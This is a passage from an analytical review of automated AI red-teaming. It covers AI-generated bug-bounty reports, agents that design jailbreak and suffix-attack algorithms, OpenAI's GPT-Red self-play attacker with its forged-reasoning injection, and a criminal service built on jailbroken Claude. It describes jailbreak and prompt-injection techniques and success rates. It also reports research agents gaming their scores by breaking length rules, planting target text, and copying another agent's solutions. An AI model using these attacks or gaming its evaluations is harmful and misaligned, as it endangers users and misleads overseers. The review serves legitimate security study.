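Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the bounty ended. Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026), wrote that by May they were coming in at twice the 2025 rate and their quality was higher than ever. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that false reports had practically disappeared since spring and that every recent report had involved AI. Removing the reward may have driven away people who were guessing, but the models also improved during those months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the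 better reports.

Accurate reports created a different burden, because someone still has to decide how much each one matters. In November, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The developers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and rejected four, one of which would have introduced the flaw it described (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). A slide in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg 2026) gives an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have cost $128,000 in labour.

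Organisations with more money have had similar trouble. HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which had paid more than $1.5 million for flaws in open-source software since 2012 (CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*, 2026). On 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its own open-source bounty, saying that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google's experience was quite unlike Stenberg's, possibly because Google was still paying, so people had a reason to submit even reports that were unlikely to be valid.

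Bounties have survived by becoming more selective. GitHub split its programme into a public and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google raised its top Android reward to $1.5 million and cut its payments for Chrome, to direct people towards serious flaws that AI is less likely to find (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, staff reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

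Automation also produces duplicate reports. Stenberg's slides attribute many of curl's duplicates to several people running the same tools. Sprague (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, argues in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that people who hunt with the same models share the same blind spots, which makes human expertise more valuable. Her company sells access to human hunters, but the duplicates support her claim about shared blind spots. Aisle's success after two other systems had stopped suggests that a different tool can restore some variety, even without more people.

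### Where language models differ

Maillart and colleagues counted bugs, which correspond more closely to attack instances than to attack classes. A newcomer who found another memory error of a familiar kind added to the total. The study is therefore decent evidence that a larger crowd finds more faults, but it doesn't directly test whether it finds more kinds of fault. Lin and colleagues listed twelve sub-categories of jailbreak, which is too few to fit a curve like the one for bug hunters.

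Confirming a find is also harder with language models. A software flaw usually crashes a program or exposes data, and an ordinary program can check for that, as XBOW's did. A chatbot may refuse a request once and answer it the next time, and someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Sorting reports overwhelmed curl's developers, even though they could often run a test case that came with the report, and it could be worse for a company that receives thousands of machine-written jailbreaks. Duplicates are harder to recognise too. Two bug reports that point to the same line of code plainly describe the same flaw, but a company may have to attempt a repair before it can tell whether two jailbreaks exploit the same weakness.

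Bug hunters do well by moving between companies because each company's software has its own faults, but language models share more of theirs. Attacks that broke the best-defended model in Gray Swan's contest often worked on all the others, so a tester who moves to a different model may find fewer new attacks. However, a new class of attack is worth more than a typical bug, since it may reveal a weakness in every company's models. A company running its own bounty has little reason to pay for the benefit to other companies.

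## AI agents that write new attack algorithms

Programs like GCG and PAIR find attacks automatically, but people designed their search methods. Researchers have since used AI agents to design these methods too. An agent writes an attack algorithm, tests it and revises it based on the results. If agents can invent new kinds of attack this way, companies will need fewer people to search for such attacks.

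In *Claudini* (2026), the agent was usually Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researchers gave it 33 earlier attack methods, their scores, and a script that tested any new method with a fixed amount of compute. The agent read the existing methods and results, wrote a new method as a program, ran it, and used the score to plan its next attempt. Each new program joined the collection, so later programs could build on it. The agent worked alone, though the researchers could step in if it got stuck or began to cheat.

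The design comes from autoresearch, a project in which Andrej Karpathy had an agent improve the code for training a small language model. Here the agent wrote improved versions of programs like GCG, and those programs found the attack strings.

### Results on two defended models

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. An attack succeeded if the model judged a harmful message to be safe. The agent practised on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested its algorithms on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method succeeded on 48% of them, while the agent's best algorithms succeeded on 75% in one run and 80% in a second. The researchers reported the most successful version from each run, which slightly overstates the agent's performance, but luck can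 hardly explain the second run's lead of 13 requests out of 40 over the earlier method.

In another experiment, the agent wrote algorithms that made small open-weight models output ten randomly chosen tokens. Random text has no meaning to exploit, so a better score should reflect a better search. The researchers then tested the algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an injection-resistant model the agent had never seen, to try to make it print one fixed word instead of doing what its user had asked. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 tasks. The best earlier method succeeded on 82%, even after a standard tuning program had tried 100 combinations of settings for it.

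The algorithm that scored 100% also had a lower average loss on random tokens, across five models, than any earlier method, but it did slightly worse than the original GCG on Llama 2. Like GCG, all these algorithms need access to the target model's parameters.

### What the agents owed to earlier methods

To find out how much the agents depended on human work, the researchers repeated the random-token experiment but gave them only GCG. The table shows each agent's lowest loss and the corresponding typical probability the model assigned to each target token.

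| Agent | All 33 methods supplied | Only GCG supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 (89%) | 2.12 (12%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 (35%) | 6.03 (0.2%) |

Even the restricted agents could search the internet for help. Claude found a published method called Probe Sampling and downloaded the second model that the method needed. Claude reached a loss of 2.12, beating the 3.78 of the strongest supplied method before tuning, so it could improve a lot from a poor start, though partly by using a published idea. GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. At one point it noticed that a Claude agent was using the same computers and tried to build on that agent's solutions, so the researchers stopped the run and resumed it from an earlier point.

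With the full library, the agents mainly merged published methods and then tuned the result. The best algorithm in the random-token experiment combined two published methods, ADC and LSGM, and was one of 46 versions that differed only in their settings. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, independently arrived at the same combination. The two safeguard runs, both by Claude, ended with very different algorithms, so agents don't always converge on the same design.

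The researchers found few new ideas, mostly ways to escape when a search got stuck. One program counted the steps since its last improvement and, after too many, replaced part of the string at random. In the random-token experiment, programs with this feature reached a loss of 0.37 at best, worse than the merged algorithm's 0.12. A related technique, iterated local search, was part of the algorithm that broke the safeguard model 80% of the time. That technique was already in a 2003 handbook, so it was new only to this kind of attack.

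The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. Late in the first safeguard run, Claude began using longer strings than the rules allowed and starting each search from the previous best answer. Its practice loss fell sharply, but these tricks didn't help on new requests. In the random-token experiment, GPT-5.5 noticed within eight attempts that it could put the target text into the starting string. The researchers called this approach valid but unintended and told the model to stop. The approach was one of the less predictable ideas in the study, and it did worse against Meta-SecAlign than the tuned older methods.

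### Whether the set-up was to blame

*Claudini* describes the algorithms as novel in its abstract, but reports seeing no "fundamental algorithmic novelty" in its discussion. Both can be true, because a new combination of old parts is a new algorithm.

The researchers suspect that their set-up, rather than a fixed limit of the models, kept the agents from doing more. The loop treated each complete attack run as one step, so an agent mostly learned whether a finished program worked. A person would test a partial idea, look at where it failed and develop an intuition for the problem. The researchers therefore regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

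That is plausible, but they didn't test a loop with smaller steps. The scoring may matter as much, because it rewarded only a lower loss, and merging two good methods is a safer way to lower the loss than trying something strange. The set-up also fixed the form of the attack, since every program had to produce a short string. The experiment therefore tested whether agents could invent better ways to search within a known class of attack, not whether they could find a new class.

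Agents behave similarly in other research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best that one model produced for one task. After manual review, only three counted as novel, while 16 exploited a loophole in the scoring. The novel ones didn't come mainly from the models with the best results. Because novel solutions were rare here too, it is less likely that one badly designed loop caused the shortage of ideas in *Claudini*, though the agents in both studies were working for a score. Newer models have replaced Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, so neither study shows what the best current agents can do.

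### EvoSynth and AutoRISE

Two other systems write programs that produce readable jailbreaks, which gives them more room to invent new attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) present one of them, EvoSynth, in *Evolve the Method, Not the Prompts*, and say it can invent "entirely new" attack methods. One agent chooses a general approach, such as role-play, and a specific idea for using it. A second writes a program that turns a harmful request into a prompt, then rewrites the program after seeing the target's reply and a judge's verdict. A third picks a program from the collection and carries on the conversation with the target. A coordinator decides what to change after a failure.

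EvoSynth's attacks succeeded on an average of 95.9% of requests across seven models. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, they succeeded on 85.5%, compared with 52.5% for the best competing method. Removing the agent that writes programs lowered the average to 68.1%.

The evidence for invention is much weaker. Chen and colleagues measured how far apart the prompts were in meaning and got a median distance of 0.82, against 0.63 for the rival system. They argue that a system reusing a few known strategies would inevitably produce similar prompts. But a program can make prompts look very different by shuffling their parts and varying the encoding. Their main example of a new class does roughly that, assembling a story at random from a set of components and then adding layers of encoding. Fiction and encoding were both old techniques by 2025, so this is a stacked attack.

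Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AUTORISE*, make a more careful case. The three Microsoft researchers had Claude Code edit a program containing nine known techniques, including role-play, encodings and planted examples. After each five-minute test, the agent kept its edit if the score rose and otherwise undid it. The score was

S = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + subjects + targets)

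where the last two terms measured how many harmful subjects and target models the attacks covered. "Novelty" meant only that a prompt differed enough in meaning from those of the previous three rounds. The agent earned nothing extra for using a weakness that nobody had used before.

The researchers tested whether freedom to rewrite the program mattered by running the agent against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules. In the later rounds, the agent succeeded on 46% of attempts when it could change only numbers, 64% when it could also add written descriptions of new techniques, and 79% when it could change anything. They ran the agent only once under each set of rules, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

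Given full freedom, the agent produced eight attacks that the researchers call inventions. Each wraps the request in a professional document, such as a peer review, a training manual or testimony under oath. The researchers say each combines two or more of the original techniques. One just attaches the opening of one document to the body of another.

The original techniques worked only 1–2% of the time against the stronger models, GPT-5.4 and o4-mini. The agent then switched to two other techniques, which produced 97% of its successes. It taught GPT-5.4 a made-up cipher through examples, and for o4-mini it placed many harmless questions and answers before the harmful request. Both techniques belong to families that people had documented by 2024, and the starting program already included simpler versions of each. Still, the agent worked out that the old versions were failing and found stronger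 ones. The two main runs, including an earlier one on weaker models, cost $116 in total.

This agent also had much of what the *Claudini* researchers thought their own agent lacked. It could read individual replies and the judges' reasons, and it kept a notebook of hypotheses. Its instructions were to invent techniques not yet in the literature, but it still mostly recombined and strengthened known ones. This is some evidence that better feedback is not enough to produce new techniques.

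### Applying the novelty test

*RedDarwin* (2026) describes a newer system that comes closer to finding a new class of attack. It lists ten candidate "skills" that the system's agents found without starting from any particular earlier skill. Some of them change the task the target model has to solve, which goes beyond varying the wording. One describes an outcome and has the model work out the causes, and another has it restore missing content instead of decoding a hidden message. But the Rome researchers' folktales had also hidden harmful material inside an analytical task, so the underlying weakness may be the same. Some of the skills also failed consistently on particular models.

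| System | What the agents produced | New weakness? | Many instances? | Gets past repairs for older classes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Claudini* | Better searches for suffixes | No | Yes | Yes, but tuned older methods usually did too |
| EvoSynth | Randomly assembled stories with encodings | No | Yes | Often, against commercial models |
| AutoRISE, GPT-4.1 | Requests inside professional documents | No | Yes | Unclear |
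| AutoRISE, stronger models | Taught cipher; many planted examples | No | Yes | Sometimes: 12% on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini |
| *RedDarwin* | Tasks based on reconstruction or working backwards | Possibly | Probably | Unclear |

The last condition is the hardest to judge from published results. EvoSynth reports that nearly 90% of its attacks got past the filter Llama Guard, but Llama Guard is a general filter rather than a fix made for encoded stories.

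An attack can be useful without being new. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) had an agent look for weaknesses in AI agents already in use and record each as a concept that could apply to other tasks. Attacks based on these concepts succeeded 47% of the time with one attempt per new task, compared with 33% for the strongest search program.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) deliberately rely on recombination in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. They took about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 tactics from the WildTeaming collection, which allow more than 8 trillion combinations of one request and two tactics. They trained a small neural network to predict which combinations were likely to work. Across 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B, random combinations succeeded 9% of the time, while those the network chose succeeded up to 45% of the time.

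### How similar language models' ideas are

One possible reason for the lack of invention is that language models tend to produce similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 answers per request from each model. For the 25 models it describes in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity in meaning above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

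In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. But two answers to the same request share a subject and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs typically score about 0.7, and that 20–32% of them exceed 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

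Neither study shows that models' answers vary less than people's. People have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Using several models may not add much variety. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), researchers asked 12 leading models to propose hypotheses that would extend published papers. On one set of papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, compared with 3.6 when each came from a different model. If the same is true of attack ideas, a company that runs its agents on several developers' models will get less variety than it might expect.

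Judging ideas one at a time can hide this problem. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a blind comparison in which reviewers rated a model's research ideas as more novel than experts'. But the model often repeated itself. In a later study, ideas that had seemed highly novel did poorly when researchers carried them out.

### Attempts to widen the range

Changing the prompt makes models' answers somewhat more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors in several ways, such as telling them to write as a poet known for startling images. By one measure, the answers became almost three times as diverse in meaning. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. Measured diversity can therefore rise a lot without many new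 ideas, which is another reason to doubt EvoSynth's argument.

Verbalized sampling is a way of prompting a model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a version of it to write test inputs for agents that operate computers. This version produced more varied inputs than asking for one at a time, especially with stronger models. But in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling did about as well as simply asking for all the answers together.

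Changing the model itself may increase variety more. Training a model to be a helpful assistant tends to concentrate its answers on a few familiar ones. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes restoring some of the model's layers to their state before that training. This recovered some of the lost variety while keeping the answers accurate, and it still helped when the researchers added verbalized sampling. *PRISM* (2026) instead trains a model to give different valid answers in response to an internal signal. This preserved variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where models otherwise tend to settle on the same few solutions.

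A model with more varied output would at least give an attacking agent more to try. But these experiments measured how much the answers to questions or the test inputs varied, not whether any of them were new to the field. A model could score very well for diversity by producing all twelve known families of jailbreak in equal numbers, without producing a new one.

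## OpenAI's trained attackers, from Atlas to GPT-Red

In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated red teamers often repeated known strategies or came up with new attacks that didn't work. By July 2026, it was crediting its own automated attacker with a new class of attack. In between, the company put far more computing power into training language models to attack.

### Rewarding difference as well as success

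A model that earns a reward only for success will find one attack that works and keep repeating it. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this by splitting the job in two. First, a language model produced thousands of goals, such as getting a chatbot to explain one particular crime, with a question for checking whether an attack had met each goal. The researchers then trained a second model to make a series of attempts at each goal. After the first attempt, its reward was

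R = S × D × L

where S measures success, D measures difference from the closest earlier attempt, and L is lower for long prompts. The researchers added L because the attacker could easily seem original by padding its prompts with arbitrary text. Before calculating D, they removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal, so that D would measure style and tactics.

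Multiplying the success and difference terms keeps the attacker from neglecting either one. Suppose a repeated attack scores 1.0 for success and 0.1 for difference, and a new one scores 0.6 for both. Averaging the scores would give the two attacks almost the same reward, 0.55 and 0.60, while multiplying them gives 0.10 and 0.36.

The table shows the results for jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo.

| Attacker | Success rate per attempt | Diversity of style |
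|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Trained for success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Trained on specific goals, with varied examples | 89% | 0.31 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method succeeded somewhat less often, but its attacks were much more varied. However, this table counts an attack as successful if a general moderation filter flagged the result. When the researchers checked whether the answer met the specific goal, the versions trained to make several attempts succeeded only about 3% of the time, because they had mostly learned to trigger the filter.

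The reward also compared each attack only with the attacker's own recent attempts. An attacker could earn it by switching from role-play to a fake news article and then to a poem, without trying anything new to the field. Beutel and colleagues admitted that diversity was hard to measure. One rival method scored fairly well for diversity, though its attacks looked very similar to a human reader.

### The attacker for the Atlas browser

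OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. The browser includes an agent that can read web pages and emails, click, and type on the user's behalf, so anyone who can put text where the agent will read it can try a prompt injection. On 22 December, the company described an attacker it had trained by reinforcement learning to find such injections (OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025)).

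The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if it had encountered the text. The simulator returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting a final version. It can see why an attempt failed, whereas a criminal could see only that it failed, because OpenAI hides the agent's full reasoning from outsiders.

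OpenAI said that its attacker had found strategies that "did not appear in our human red teaming campaign or external reports", and that a new class of attacks had prompted a security update. In the one example it published, the attacker wrote an email telling the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

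That shows an attacker can plan a harmful action that fits into a longer task, but the agent still failed by treating text it was reading as an instruction, a mistake Goodside and Preamble had reported in 2022. OpenAI didn't describe the new class or say whether the example belonged to it. It also didn't report how many people took part in the human campaign or how long it lasted. Without these details, outsiders can't check the claim of novelty.

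Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports a different objection from sceptics. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, said that automated searches can catch obvious failures but don't settle what an agent may do or whose instructions it should follow. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection removes the boundary between data and instructions. If they are right, an automated attacker could keep finding new injections for years without making the browser safe. OpenAI partly agreed, writing that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

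### How GPT-Red and its opponents trained together

OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a version of GPT-5.5 trained to attack other models, on 15 July 2026. The training used about as much computing power as the company's reinforcement learning for a flagship model. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest documented safety training run.

They used self-play, in which attacker and defender learn from the same contest. Each round goes as follows:

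1. The system picks a task for a defending model, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a harmful goal for the attacker, such as stealing a password.
2. It picks a place where a real outsider could plant text, such as one search result or the body of an email.
3. GPT-Red tries out attacks on the defender and submits its best one.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, which earn nothing.
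5. The defender carries on with its task after reading the attack. GPT-Red earns a reward if the harmful goal succeeds, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its work.
6. Both models update their parameters.

Self-play continually searches for new attacks on language models, a method that had worked for image recognition. In a smaller experiment, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker began by simply telling the model to ignore its instructions, and more complex attacks appeared only later in training. Defenders trained against a learning attacker also became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

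When trained against a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so the researchers used many defenders with different strengths. In one test, they trained an attacker against nine models and replayed the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. The attacks didn't always work on the other models, which suggests that the attacker was targeting each model's particular weaknesses.

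### Tests outside the training tasks

The researchers tested GPT-Red on a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and sell it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. Its attack included false data that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator. The practical result was impressive, but impersonating someone in authority is an old technique.

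In another test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools did about as well on the easy scenarios but got stuck on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept making progress. The training therefore seems to have added to the underlying model's skill.

### The comparison with people

The best-known result comes from a replica of the indirect prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran in late 2025. According to Wallace and colleagues, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in its training.

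GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but the conditions were far from equal.

| | Contestants | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Their own experience | A very large training run against related GPT models |
| Time on GPT-5.1 | Only the last of the contest's three waves | No figure in hours |
| Attempts | Fewer on GPT-5.1 than on any other model | Repeated trials before each final attack |
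| Choice of target | Any of up to 13 models, with names hidden | GPT-5.1 in every scenario |
| Information | The conversation so far, the exact action to cause, and the agent's response | The target's full response, often with the probability of each token |

The 13% is also hard to interpret. It is probably not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Dziemian and colleagues collected 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario, so people must have broken at least 13 of the 41 scenarios (32%), and possibly many more.

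The 13% may instead be the average success rate of individual attacks, which is how Wallace and colleagues describe the measure in their paper. In that case, they compared a mix of good and bad human attacks with attacks that GPT-Red had refined through trial runs. They also describe replacing the human attacks in the contest's dataset with new ones. About 96% of the attacks in the full dataset first succeeded against models other than GPT-5.1, so if OpenAI replayed that dataset, the human score would mostly reflect attacks aimed at other models.

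Another result in the same test suggests that 13% was easy to match. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote one untested attack per scenario, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target. Practice against the target therefore explains part of GPT-Red's lead, and training explains the rest.

The result is still a big change from October 2025, when contestants as a group beat the search program that Nasr and colleagues tested. GPT-Red's 84% would be a good score even compared with a large crowd's. But nobody has compared GPT-Red with a crowd's combined results on the same target, or with a few of the best contestants given the same time and information. Wallace and colleagues say the result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than people, who may find scenarios or classes of attack that it does not consider.

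### Whether GPT-Red found a new class of attack

OpenAI's main example of a discovery is the "fake chain-of-thought" attack. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. An early version of GPT-Red planted text that resembled the target's own reasoning, including a made-up policy and a decision to follow it. The target then acted as though it had reached that decision itself. These attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1.

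Wallace and colleagues call this a novel class of attack in OpenAI's announcement, but in a footnote to the paper they say more cautiously that it was "independently novel" when their attacker found it. They don't say when it found the technique. Contestants used it in Gray Swan's contest on AI agents in spring 2025, so people probably found it first.

A third group reached the same idea separately. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) planted forged reasoning in requests to six OpenAI models. Plain harmful requests and standard jailbreaks worked at most 4% of the time. With forged reasoning, the success rate was 17% to 52% for models in the GPT-5 family and over 80% for the other three. Two of the three researchers list no institution, so this is a rare case of people outside companies and universities helping to document a family of attacks.

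Their experiments also help show which weakness the attack exploits. A model receives a conversation with labels marking which parts come from the user, from a web page or from its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues argue that the model judges the source of a text mostly by how the text sounds. Forged reasoning worked about as well when it was absurd, for example when it permitted a drug recipe because the user was wearing a green shirt. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style of the model's own reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They also trained a simple classifier to infer from a model's internal activity which source the model was attributing each word to. Text in the style of reasoning registered as the model's own reasoning 85% of the time on average, even when it was labeled as coming from the user.

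The same confusion explains older attacks. In 1,000 ordinary prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% when the model was least confused about the source to 70% when it was most confused. Fake reasoning is therefore a stronger way to exploit the weakness behind other prompt injections, and it isn't a new class of attack if attacks are grouped by the weakness they exploit. It does count as new if they are grouped by the repairs that stop them, because existing repairs had not covered it. The models that Ye and colleagues attacked mostly resisted ordinary injections, but fake reasoning succeeded against them 56% to 70% of the time.

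This is the strongest evidence so far that a machine can find such an attack without a person supplying the idea. The agents in *Claudini* and AutoRISE mostly recombined the methods they started with, whereas GPT-Red began using fake reasoning during training, after simpler attacks had stopped working. But the technique could have been in the underlying model's training data, since a description of Gray Swan's contest on agents was public by mid-2025.

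Most of the other attacks that Wallace and colleagues publish rely on known techniques, such as false system messages, invented error reports and encoded words. Some exploit the scoring instead of the model. In one, the rules banned symbols and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. The researchers were impressed by the variety of GPT-Red's attacks, but they judged that variety by reading examples and did not count how many different weaknesses the attacks exploited.

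### What people still did

OpenAI's researchers chose the harmful goals, adapted ordinary training tasks for practising attacks, and decided what an outsider could realistically control. They wrote the rules for scoring success and rejecting invalid attacks. After training, they read the attacks, recognised fake reasoning as a type of attack, and named it. They also checked doubtful results by hand.

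These choices limit what GPT-Red can discover. It normally edits one piece of text in a position that somebody else chose, so it is unlikely to find an attack that splits instructions between an email and a calendar entry. For jailbreaks, the researchers rejected any attack that didn't look like a plausible conversation with a user. That rule keeps the training realistic, but it would have excluded GCG's nonsense suffixes, the one family of attacks that machines found first.

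GPT-Red also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on prompt injections in text. People can partly make up for these gaps, because GPT-Red responds well to examples and general advice about strategy. A tester with an unusual idea could describe it and let GPT-Red work out the variations.

### Effects on later models

OpenAI used earlier versions of the attacker to train its models, starting with GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (OpenAI's two accounts differ), and used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

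| Attacks | Earlier model | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red in the replica contest | 84% of scenarios (GPT-5.1) | Under 4% of attempts |
| Fake reasoning | 95% (GPT-5.1) | 4% |
| Attacks by human contestants | 13% (GPT-5.1), if this is an average over attacks | None confirmed |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | – | 0.05% |
| Attacks and tasks held back from training | – | From 11% to just under 50% |

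The last row is the best test of whether GPT-5.6 learned to resist attacks in general. For part of it, the researchers trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also excluded all agentic coding tasks from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, but scored far below the near-perfect results in the other rows. Some errors came from faulty grading.

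GPT-Red finished training before GPT-5.6 learned from its attacks, so the low figures don't show how well GPT-5.6 would resist an attacker trained against it. OpenAI says further self-play has already found new threats to existing models. It also says that GPT-5.6 lost no general ability and did not start refusing legitimate requests, which would have made it look safer.

Ye and colleagues doubt that training on attacks solves the problem, because a model may memorise known patterns without learning to tell who wrote a text. They didn't test GPT-5.6. Their classifier could help settle the question, but it needs access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for closed models like this one.

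There is little outside assessment of GPT-Red. CSET's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) announces an article in which Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, calls the results promising and says she expects human expertise to remain very important. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, which also prevents other researchers from repeating the comparison with people.

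## Whether attackers or defenders gain automated invention first

GPT-Red, the program that has come closest to finding a new class of attack by itself, belongs to an AI developer. This suggests defenders may automate the search first, but that will help them only if they fix the weaknesses it finds before attackers have a similar program.

### What developers have

A developer can use its strongest model for weeks or months before anyone outside the company can. It can also switch off its own safeguards one at a time, read the target's full reasoning, record the target's internal activity and make millions of attempts without risking a ban. Few attackers could afford a training run as large as GPT-Red's. If the developer finds a weakness early enough, it can fix the problem before any criminal has used the model.

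Not every company makes good use of these advantages. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. An attacker who doesn't care which model helps can choose the weakest.

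### What attackers have

An attacker needs only one class of attack that works, while a developer has to find and repair all of them.

Open-weight models also let attackers work unobserved. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute, people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and disable its filters, and the developer can't repair copies already in circulation. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the institute tested two newer open-weight models on hacking tasks and met little resistance. One occasionally refused, but complied when the testers repeated the request a few times.

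Some attacks work on more than one model, so an attacker can develop them on an open-weight model and use them on a commercial one. CyberScoop's podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks from small open-weight models that worked directly on leading systems. But attacks that work on a weak model can fail against a well-defended one, as they did in Gray Swan's contest.

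Attackers can also sell the attacks they find, or copy attacks from others. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, a June 2026 bulletin from the security company ZeroFox, reports that people were offering Claude jailbreaks on a Telegram channel. An inventor who sells a jailbreak takes a risk, because the developer can buy it too and train a filter on it.

### A criminal service built on Claude

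One case from 2026 shows how much an attacker can do without inventing anything. In March, someone calling himself Trim posted a guide on a Russian-language crime forum to getting Claude Opus to write malware. About three months later, on 21 June, he announced AI Pentest Checker, a product that scans a website for security flaws and produces a report in under ten minutes. Maor (2026), writing for the security company Cato Networks in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, reports that the service used a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to make serious flaws worse, and the open-weight model GLM-5 to write up how to exploit them. Maor dates the guide to 13 March, while Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March.

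The guide listed six jailbreak techniques. The ones Maor describes rely on a false professional context, a narrow technical framing or a softer version of a refused request. People had used similar methods since ChatGPT's first months. Trim also took most of the guide's other parts from elsewhere. He told readers where to buy access to Claude for $4, adapted instructions that had reportedly leaked from Claude Fable 5, and added 14 existing scanning tools. For times when Claude kept refusing, he recommended other models, including a copy of GLM-5 with its refusals removed.

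Much of this account rests on Trim's own posts, which were partly advertising. Maor mentions free access for the first 50 testers and a search for business partners, but no paying customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives some support to the idea that criminals make do with what already works. It covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and only one case involved its most capable class of models. Criminals may have found the lesser models good enough, or they may have tried the most capable ones, which are better guarded, and failed. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects.

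### Reasoning models that jailbreak other models

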